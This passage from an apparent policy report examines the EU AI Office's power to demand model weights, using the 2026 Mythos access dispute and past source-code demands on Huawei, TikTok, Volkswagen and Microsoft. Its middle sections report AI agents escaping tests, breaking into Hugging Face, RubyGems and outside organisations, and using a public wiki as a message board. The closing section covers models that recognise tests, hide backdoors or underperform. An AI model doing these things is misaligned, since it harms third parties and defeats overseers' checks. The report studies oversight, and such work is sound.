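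*Frontier AI Auditing* is more pessimistic about what deep access can achieve. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company they are auditing only at the fourth. Nobody can yet reliably predict everything a frontier model will do by reading its weights.

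Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. A model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released, and an examiner who studies only the weights would not learn who had access to the model or who ignored a warning about it. Fortune reported that the Commission already reserves the right to interview employees during investigations.

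### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models offer a partial test of whether agencies are held back by not having weights. Anyone can download these models, so if lack of access were the main obstacle, agencies should understand them much better than closed models.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on general performance, how easily attackers could hijack or trick them, and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. An examiner can test all of this by sending inputs and reading outputs, so although CAISI had the weights available, most of its evaluation did not require them.

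This may reflect what American officials wanted to know, since comparing American models with a foreign competitor's requires tests that work on both. It is therefore only weak evidence that CAISI could not have done a deeper analysis.

Researchers at the British institute and the nonprofit EleutherAI did a deeper analysis in 2025, using models they had trained themselves. They removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then fine-tuned the models to see how easily the knowledge would come back. Such tests require control of the weights, and these showed that the filtered models resisted much of the tampering. But the models had about 7 billion weights, roughly one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

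In the EU, FAR.AI's consortium, whose contract includes assessments of frontier models, could do this work. Open-weight models would let it and the AI Office practise white-box methods without an access decision, a secure building or a legal dispute with a provider. They would be less useful for practising the rest of an investigation, because downloading a model does not give investigators the company's internal test reports or a chance to interview its employees.

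### The gap, task by task

The table gives a rough judgement of what the AI Office could do in late 2026.

| Task | Access needed | Could the AI Office do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the required documents exist and are complete | Documents | Yes, with its own staff |
| Check whether a provider reported its tests honestly | Internal records, interviews, a repeat of the test | Yes, for a few providers at a time |
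| Test for a known danger, such as help with a biological weapon | Queries, with safeguards off | Yes, with its contractors |
| Bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning | Grey-box access or the weights | Probably, with outside experts on the provider's systems |
| Search for backdoors or deliberate underperformance | White-box access | It could try, but a clean result would prove little |
| Rule out serious deception by the provider | Everything above and more | No, and neither could anyone else |
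| Guard its own copy of a closed model's weights | Custody | Doubtful |

For the first three tasks, the Commission mainly lacks staff, which it could fix by hiring. It started with these tasks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More staff would help less with backdoors and deception, because no one has the methods.

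Even a small unit could carry out some deep examinations. If ten of the safety unit's roughly 40 staff worked on nothing else, and each examination took six people three months, they could complete six or seven a year, enough to examine each leading provider about once. They could not keep up with every new model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks.

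## What the EU obtained from AI companies in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos, was so good at hacking that it threatened cybersecurity worldwide. It withheld the model from the public and gave a preview to a small group, mainly American companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). The European Commission also sought access, and its efforts are the closest thing so far to a test of Article 92. The test is imperfect because nobody has reported that the Commission asked for the weights, and much of the bargaining took place before it could compel anything.

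### The dispute over Mythos

By 11 May the Commission had been trying for weeks and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, without success. Large American banks, but not European banks, could already test their defences against Mythos. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

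LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once the powers began in the summer, "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos. The words "if needed" meant the Commission could still choose not to seek access, and Regnier did not explain what kind of access he meant.

Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, was milder when she spoke to a parliamentary committee on 6 May. She said that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August. She hoped that if Anthropic released Mythos to the public, it would have taken the precautions it promised by signing the Code of Practice. She said her office had analysed the model and found "significant capabilities". The office had no access to Mythos, so its analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and others had disclosed.

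George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model with similar abilities. Schaefer calls the model ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and reports that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. But LaCasse describes the offer as still under discussion.

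Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the programme in which selected organisations were testing the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get access.

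The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández reported that an ENISA source cautioned that nothing was confirmed. Meanwhile, the Commission was looking ahead to August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote in a reply to a Polish MEP, which Pisonero Hernández also reported, that requests for information and, "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

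In June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with the preview kept it, including the security company Dragos, but that the order cut off ENISA. ENISA had apparently been promised access but had not yet received it. On 1 July the Commission said that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026). A few days earlier, the US government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the current version, to certain American organisations (*Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, Euronews, 2026).

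The Commission's powers began on 2 August. On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. By then Washington had lifted its restrictions, and the two sides had spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use Mythos, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

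ENISA received permission to use the model about 100 days after the offer. This permission amounts to black-box access. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission suggested that ENISA would see the weights or internal states.

Access also went to an agency, ENISA, that does not enforce the AI Act. ENISA helps to defend European networks, so it has reason to examine what Mythos can find in other people's software, while the AI Office has to check whether Anthropic properly assessed and reduced the model's risks. ENISA supports the AI Office's parent department in the Commission, so some of its findings may reach the regulators, but they would come from tests that the AI Office did not run and that were designed for another purpose.

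### The first formal requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received one. The Commission asked how they prevent humans or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

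The Commission therefore began by asking companies how well they guard their weights, without asking for the weights themselves. The answers could still help it demand access later. If a company has written that it lets outside testers examine a model's internal states, it will find it hard to argue that the Commission's experts cannot safely do the same.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, though Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives that figure for companies that received requests of any kind. In May, Christoph wrote that AI providers were watching whether the Commission would use such requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. Under either count, the requests partly answer that question. Christoph thought the choice mattered because some platforms seem to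 have taken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. In August Virkkunen said that the safety request had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in very close dialogue with some of them. In mid-September *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing Agence Europe, reported that the requests had gone mainly to companies without such informal contact. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. On 12 October *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reported that Virkkunen had now named both companies as recipients, along with several Chinese firms.

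According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October. Most likely, the two companies avoided a formal request in August because they were talking to the AI Office, but this only delayed it by some weeks. However, the topics Virkkunen listed in October closely match those of August, so the companies may have received the August request after all.

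### Warnings and further questions

The October requests concerned two incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site where programmers download software. That day Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned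 a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a recall, so a recall threat does not depend on anyone's ability to analyse weights. The recall warning may therefore have worried companies more than the prospect of an inspection. A recall would also be drastic, because European businesses that depend on the model would lose access to it.

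In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The scientific panel had already discussed that problem and incidents of lost control at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

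Answering most of these questions requires a company's records and staff more than its weights. Weights may help an examiner study why a model tends to break out of a test, but they do not record which systems it entered, which faulty settings let it reach the internet or when somebody noticed. The Commission therefore has a respectable reason for not having used Article 92 so far.

By early December, the Commission had made no access decision against either company, and none against any other provider is publicly known. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc also cites Bloomberg's sources, who said the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could begin in December or slip to January. Opening proceedings would not in itself give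 the AI Office access to a model. Under the implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, proceedings are preparation for a possible decision on fines.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic could dispute the Commission's authority because both break-ins happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He said its drafters never imagined rogue agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the interview in detail.

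An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. This may be one reason the Commission asked in November where the incidents had affected the EU.

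In December, Bloomberg's sources described a second argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would reach further than the escape argument, which covers only accidents with effects in the EU, because it might apply to a company whose model never escaped. It also seems harder to reconcile with the exemption. A court might accept it more readily if the company already sold a closely related model in Europe and had tested both with the same careless methods.

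Scannell is right that the wording favours the companies, but the virus comparison is partly persuasive. Exempting laboratories makes sense because the effects of laboratory work are usually contained there. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although its drafters were presumably thinking of planned trials rather than accidents.

The outcome matters for weight access because Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the Act does not cover a model until the company releases it, the Commission could not demand the weights of the unreleased models that broke out. It might have to examine a later version with different weights, and learn little about the model that caused the damage.

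### Why Anthropic made its offer

The EU had obtained the following by early December.

| What the EU obtained | Who received it | Did EU law compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models | ENISA; OpenAI also offered a cyber model to the AI Office | No |
| Use of Mythos 5 | ENISA | No |
| Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Office | No |
| Replies to formal requests for information | AI Office | Yes |
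| Model weights | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No, and no demand is known |

Anthropic's offer looks most like a concession under pressure. Anthropic made it two months before the Commission's powers began in August, but the powers could still have prompted it. Officials kept mentioning the August date, and a company that expects a demand may do better to settle early, on its own terms.

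Yet OpenAI faced the same powers from the same date and made its offer nearly three weeks before Anthropic, so the approaching deadline cannot explain the difference between them. The Commission's claim to Mythos was also legally uncertain, since Anthropic had not released the model to the public and had shared it mainly with selected American organisations. And giving ENISA access would not stop the AI Office from making its own demand under Article 92 in August, so Anthropic could gain goodwill at best.

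Rivalry fits the order of events better. LaCasse describes competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic while the EU's access to Mythos was in doubt. OpenAI's offer made Anthropic look like the company that refused, and the Commission could use that comparison. At the press briefing on 11 May, Regnier welcomed OpenAI's engagement and said that the talks with Anthropic were at a different stage. Osborne added that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". But Anthropic's offer came within days of the planned meetings in San Francisco, so officials may have settled the matter there by persuasion or by agreeing to suitable conditions.

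The need for American permission probably explains most of the delay. The US government was already opposing wider access to Mythos in May, according to Schaefer, and in June it banned access for foreigners outright. In the bargaining model, this made conceding far more damaging for a company, because letting ENISA use Mythos would have broken an order from its own government. Even a credible threat of a fine would have done little to change its decision. French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin warned in May that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if the US government decided which models it was allowed to see.

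A demand for weights would meet even more resistance from the American government. If it will not let foreigners use a model, it is very unlikely to let them hold a copy. The Commission also has reasons not to provoke Washington, since it was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI in November, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk.

Companies may also have doubted whether European agencies could handle such a model. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be trying to give access only to the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas the UK's AI Security Institute had "a proven track record". This was Law's own interpretation, but the long talks about secure access fit it, and LaCasse mentions a Politico report that some AI Office officials themselves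 considered their agency understaffed. OpenAI was willing to share its cyber model with the AI Office, which suggests that it did not have the same doubts or that it thought leaked access to its model would do less harm.

The British comparison also shows that an agency can build this kind of trust without any power to compel companies. Anthropic would probably have made some offer to the EU even if the Commission's powers had started a year later, because OpenAI's offer and the anger in the Parliament would have been the same. The prospect of those powers starting in August may have brought the offer forward or made it more generous, but nobody outside the negotiations knows enough to say by how much.

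### How the three views fare

The view that the power is only a political signal fits the AI Office's behaviour under Article 92 better than its enforcement of the Act as a whole. The Commission made many firm statements, from Regnier's promise in May to his warning about recalls in September, but has not used Article 92. However, it also sent requests to dozens of companies, judged voluntary documents inadequate and followed up with more questions. This work takes up the time of a small staff, and a government interested only in appearances could have made the statements without doing it.

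Outsiders have not accepted the statements as a substitute either. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it too. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should also build the capacity to check them.

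If companies were deterred, they would have taken more care or reported more honestly as August approached. The two big break-ins came too early to test this. OpenAI's handling of the Graz incident is better evidence. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it on 5 September, according to a report by The Next Web that Cornelißen cites. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it was filed.

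The new powers may have helped if OpenAI filed promptly in August, but if it waited until the story was about to become public, they failed to deter the kind of delay regulators can most easily prove. Regnier's remark that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise suggests some dissatisfaction, though possibly only with the report's content. Members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, which would suggest that the powers are not a strong deterrent, although companies had had only two months to change their habits.

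On the bargaining view, concessions should grow as a demand becomes more likely. The timing of Anthropic's offer fits this, but rivalry would have produced much the same sequence. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily may be better evidence. The companies gave them to the office that could soon compel them to answer, and they gained something in return if the August round did leave them out. The office then escalated when it found the documents inadequate. This is what bargaining under a legal threat should look like, but the threat that mattered was probably a formal request under Article 91. No report mentions a company conceding anything to keep officials away from its weights.

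The Commission now has replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AI Office cannot judge from these answers whether either company complied, it will have a legal ground under Article 92 and a clear occasion to demand access, provided that the Act covers the model. If it sends more questions instead, companies will have good reason to think that it is unwilling or unable to use the power.

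## What happened when governments demanded source code before

No government is publicly known to have forced a company to open the weights of a frontier AI model. But governments have asked for source code before, and companies have sometimes offered it. Six well-documented cases show what officials could do with the code, whether the companies gave way and, if so, why.

### Huawei: a centre that could read the code

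Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and broadband network equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It did so under an arrangement with the British government, which worried about the company's role in critical networks. Huawei owned the centre and, according to Verdict, paid for it. But its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approved the list of products they examined. From 2014 a board of officials, network operators and Huawei executives oversaw the work and reported on it every year.

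The centre had real analytic capacity. It employed 38 people at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, up from 27 in 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The AI Office's safety unit has about as many staff, but the centre had only one company to examine. Hiring was still hard, because security clearance typically took six months and few people both had the right skills and could pass. In 2018 the centre moved into a new building, which Huawei's headquarters approved to hold all of the company's source code.

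In 2018 the staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, but that release still appeared to have ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating from 2006.

Some of the findings could only have come from reading the source code. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use "safe" commands, which check that data fits into the memory set aside for it. The centre found lines that redefined a safe command as an unsafe one, so an auditor who searched the code for unsafe commands could easily miss places where one was used. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state was behind the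 defects.

However, the centre could not show that the source code it was reading matched the software in Huawei's equipment. Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that another program produces from the source code. To check for a match, the centre had to build the binary itself and compare it with the one Huawei supplied.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes two obstacles. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code, and Huawei's engineers could not get a consistent binary when they built the same product repeatedly. Huawei delivered all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than before. Engineers then worked on four pilot products and got a repeatable build for one.

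A year later, no British operator had been able to install that build, because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the HCSEC Oversight Board doubted whether the exercise was worth continuing until the company had redesigned the process. After eight years of inspections, Britain still could not be confident that its experts had read the code running in its networks.

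Expert findings alone did not get Huawei to change much. British officials had first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010. The centre reported many of the remaining problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. In 2018 the oversight board said publicly that it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. It then asked for a plan to repair the base station software. Huawei missed the first deadline, and its plan did not address the scale of the problem. Huawei made no substantive progress in another four weeks.

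The NCSC wrote to the company again, and this time Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. In a letter to members of Parliament, reported in the BBC's *Huawei*, the company said it would need three to five years to address the concerns. The board welcomed the money but described it as "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

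In 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre had reported and supplied eight product builds that matched their source code well enough for the NCSC, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). By the end of that year, Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that relied on an outdated operating system. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during the year.

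Huawei had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because the operators who bought its equipment received the centre's findings directly, and the government was reviewing how much of that equipment they could use in 5G networks. The findings did not get Huawei banned. In January 2020 the government knew about them and still allowed high-risk suppliers to provide up to 35 percent of the 5G access network, which connects devices to masts.

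Six months later it ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's press release *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributes this decision to new American sanctions, which cut the company off from products based on American chip technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain and that nobody could guarantee the security of the resulting equipment. The press release may omit other reasons, since Washington had for years been urging its allies to exclude Huawei, but in either case the decision resulted from events outside the laboratory in Banbury.

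### TikTok: too much code to review

The American government turned down TikTok's offer of source code partly because it could not check enough of the code. TikTok, a video app, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, and officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok made its last proposal in August 2022, after many months of talks. It proposed that Oracle, an American software company, would inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine that chooses each user's videos. The government could also order TikTok to shut down in the United States in certain circumstances.

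The U.S. government (2024) explained in a court filing why this was not enough. In 2022 ByteDance had put the source code at 2 billion lines, about 40 times as many as in Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years even if nothing changed, but ByteDance changed the code regularly.

These numbers make the task look somewhat harder than it was, because inspectors do not need to read every line to find a serious problem. The centre in Banbury prioritised its work by risk, and much of TikTok's code probably had little to do with recommendations or the handling of private data.

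The government had a better argument, which more reviewers would not have answered. Under the proposal, some American data would still go to China for ordinary engineering and business reasons. A monitor could see the data leave but could not tell whether ByteDance would misuse it. Manipulation of the video feed would be just as hard to prove. If videos critical of an American ally spread during a war, the reason might be that users liked them, that TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or that Beijing had ordered ByteDance to promote them.

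The shutdown power was also a weaker deterrent because, according to the filing, officials thought they were unlikely to learn of a violation in time to use it. But most of the violations that would have triggered it were easy to recognise, such as preventing Oracle from inspecting the code or running code that Oracle had not reviewed. The power therefore protected the inspections better than users' data. Officials also doubted that agents of the Chinese state would fear American fines.

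In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. TikTok challenged the law in court and presented its proposal as a milder alternative. It also blamed the government for walking away from the talks (Fortune, 2024). The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the law in December. The judges accepted that the proposal would have reduced the risks to some extent. But the government was not confident that it had the visibility and resources to monitor TikTok's promises, or that the company would keep them in good faith, and the court would not second-guess either judgment.

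Weak analytic capacity thus helped the US government justify a harsher measure than inspection. The AI Office could try similar reasoning and go straight from unsatisfactory answers to restricting a model, but it would probably have a harder time in court. American judges defer heavily to the government on national security, and the government's most fundamental objection was that ByteDance would keep some control and some data, which code review could not change. An EU court would be more likely to ask why the Commission had not first used its access under Article 92.

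The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. After several postponements, a new joint venture, mostly American-owned, took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Oracle is again responsible for reviewing the code. The volume of code was still a problem, but officials were more willing to accept an imperfect review once they had less reason to distrust the owner.

### Volkswagen: cheating that road tests exposed

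Officials caught Volkswagen's software fraud without reading its software. American regulators certified cars using a laboratory test, in which the car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University instead put measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, released in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

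Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. California and the EPA then said they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy. Volkswagen could not sell those models without certificates. In September 2015 it admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the emission controls properly only during the test.

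Moritz Contag and colleagues later worked out the details in *How They Did It* (2017) by analysing the binaries from engine control units, not the source code. They found that the software tracked how far the car had travelled over time and compared this with the curves the official tests would produce. If the car strayed from all of them, the software treated it as being on a real road. Company documents described this as an engine-noise function.

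Once the researchers knew what to look for, they wrote a program to search for it. They ran the program on about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also found a different device in cars made by Fiat Chrysler.

Analysing the software therefore showed how the fraud worked and how far it had spread, but it did not uncover the fraud or lead Volkswagen to admit it. A regulator that had demanded the source code years earlier might well have missed a few misleadingly labelled conditions among thousands of legitimate ones. The road tests let officials ask a question that Volkswagen could not answer honestly without confessing, and the company had a reason to answer because it needed the certificates.

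### Microsoft: code instead of documents

In March 2004 the European Commission ruled that Microsoft had abused its dominance of the PC operating system market. It ordered the company to give makers of rival server software complete and accurate documentation of how Windows computers and servers communicate. By the end of 2005 the Commission considered Microsoft's documentation inadequate and threatened the company with daily fines.

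Microsoft responded in January 2006 by offering to license the relevant Windows source code. The Commission answered that code did not replace the documentation it had ordered. A rival's engineers would have had to work out the rules of communication from a very large program written for another purpose. Some rivals also feared that Microsoft could later accuse them of copying its code if they looked at it.

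In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days. Microsoft kept revising the documentation while it fought the original ruling in court. It lost in September 2007 and the following month agreed to terms that satisfied the Commission.

This reverses the bargain expected under the lever view, because Microsoft offered code to avoid producing better documents. Handing over code can concede little if the recipient will struggle to understand it, and an AI provider could similarly offer an impressive-sounding inspection of its weights while withholding its internal test records. The Commission could refuse Microsoft's offer because it knew exactly what it needed and had an independent computer scientist to judge what Microsoft delivered. It could also increase the fine every day, which it cannot do under the AI Act.

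### Two demands that failed

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Computer programs place many of the orders in these markets. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed a rule called Regulation AT. It would require trading firms to keep the source code of these programs and let officials inspect it without a subpoena, a legal order that the recipient can challenge in court.

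Trading firms objected strongly because their code contained the strategies they made money from, and they doubted that the CFTC could keep it safe. A year later the agency softened its proposal so that officials would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by its commissioners. J. Christopher Giancarlo, one of the commissioners, opposed this version too and became the agency's head in 2017. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and turned to general principles for electronic trading instead.

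The CFTC kept retreating, and it withdrew the plan before its ability to analyse the code could be tested. The firms conceded nothing in return. The agency could still obtain code by subpoena when it suspected wrongdoing, though reading code may not be the best way to prove such a case. When a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in 2015 of placing large orders that he meant to cancel, the evidence included trading records and testimony from the programmer who wrote his software.

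French prosecutors made a more forceful demand as part of a criminal investigation, opened in July 2025, into whether X, Elon Musk's social network, had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. X said that month that the authorities had asked for access to the algorithm and to real-time data about posts, and that it had refused. It called the investigation politically motivated and questioned the impartiality of the experts who, it said, would examine the material.

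The prosecutors persisted and widened the investigation to cover X's chatbot, Grok, which had produced Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris, and prosecutors summoned Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. When prosecutors announced the search, they did not say that investigators had obtained the algorithm. Officers can seize papers and computers in a Paris office, but a company can keep its most important software on servers in another country, as an American provider could with its model weights.

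X's refusal did not end the investigation. Nobody outside it can say how much the refusal contributed to the search, because the complaints about Grok were serious in themselves.

### What moved the companies

The table compares the six cases. "Capacity" means the authority's ability to analyse the code, or that of experts working for it.

| Case | Capacity | Use of the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
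| Huawei | High, but unable to match most code to installed software | Specialists searched it for faults | Huawei fixed reported faults, with no overall improvement in quality in 2020 |
| TikTok | Too low, in the government's own view | None under the rejected proposal | A law forced a sale |
| Volkswagen | Not tested; outside researchers succeeded later | Explained the cheating after the admission | Volkswagen confessed when regulators withheld certification |
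| Microsoft | Enough to judge documents | None; the Commission turned it down | A €280.5 million fine, then acceptable documentation |
| Trading firms | Unknown | None under the proposed rule | The CFTC withdrew its plan |
| X | Unknown | None known; X refused access | A wider investigation and a search |

Four companies made concessions, and in each case a government could take away something the company needed. Volkswagen needed certificates, Huawei needed orders from British operators, and ByteDance stood to lose the American market. Microsoft's fines grew every day. The trading firms faced only a proposal, which they could still defeat by lobbying. X faced a criminal investigation but could keep operating in France.

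Good analysis also helped officials work out what to ask for. Huawei fixed specific vulnerabilities when the centre listed them, but general demands for better engineering achieved much less. Regulators could use the road tests to put one precise question to Volkswagen. The Commission could explain what was missing from Microsoft's documentation, so the company's offer of code did not distract it.

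The cases offer little direct support for the view that these powers are a bargaining lever, because none of the six companies is known to have conceded something else to keep officials away from its code. They offer little support for deterrence either. Huawei knew from 2010 that experts would read its code, yet it kept delivering code that broke the company's own rules. The experts were good at detecting violations, but Huawei was not fined for them, as it would have been in the inspection game. The centre's findings began to have an effect when the oversight board publicly lowered its level of assurance and operators had reason to reconsider their purchases.

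But these cases are a biased sample, because disputes reach courts and newspapers, while a company that quietly shows its code to an official, or improves it beforehand, leaves little trace. Since 2003 Microsoft has let governments examine Windows source code under a confidential programme, and the public hears little about what they find. Nevada's gaming regulator requires makers of gambling machines to submit source code before it approves their machines, and this rarely makes news. Even Huawei's centre has become less visible. The government stopped publishing the oversight reports after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

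The six cases therefore probably overstate how often companies refuse and understate how often inspection works. They may also miss the private concessions we would expect if these powers work as a bargaining lever. The finding that outside pressure matters is more likely to hold, because the less publicized examples fit it too. For example, a manufacturer shows Nevada its code because it cannot otherwise sell a gambling machine there.

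### From code to weights

Weights are harder to examine than source code in one respect. The reviewers in Banbury could point to the line that turned a safe command into an unsafe one, and Huawei could change it. Weights have no such lines, and a harmful behaviour may depend on millions of numbers that also contribute to the model's useful behaviour. An examiner who found the harmful behaviour might therefore be unable to say what the provider should change.

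The code that runs a model is a poor substitute for its weights. In March 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of the code for its recommendation system but withheld the model weights and training data. Readers could see that the system predicted how likely a user was to like or reply to a post, and how it combined these predictions, but they could not reproduce the predictions. A prosecutor who obtained only the code of such a system would have the same difficulty.

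ByteDance's constant changes to TikTok's code are a more relevant problem for examining AI models than the volume of the code, because AI companies also update their models often. Volume matters less because, although a frontier model may have trillions of weights, nobody would try to read them one by one, and an examiner can learn a lot by running the model.

Running a model resembles the road tests on Volkswagen's cars, and it has the same weakness if the model can tell it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write a rule for recognising the test, which researchers could later find. A language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and then there would be no rule to find. Contag and colleagues could search hundreds of engine programs because the official test curves were public and the devices had a common design. Signs of deception in one AI model's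 internal states may look different in another's, so examiners may have to start again with each model.

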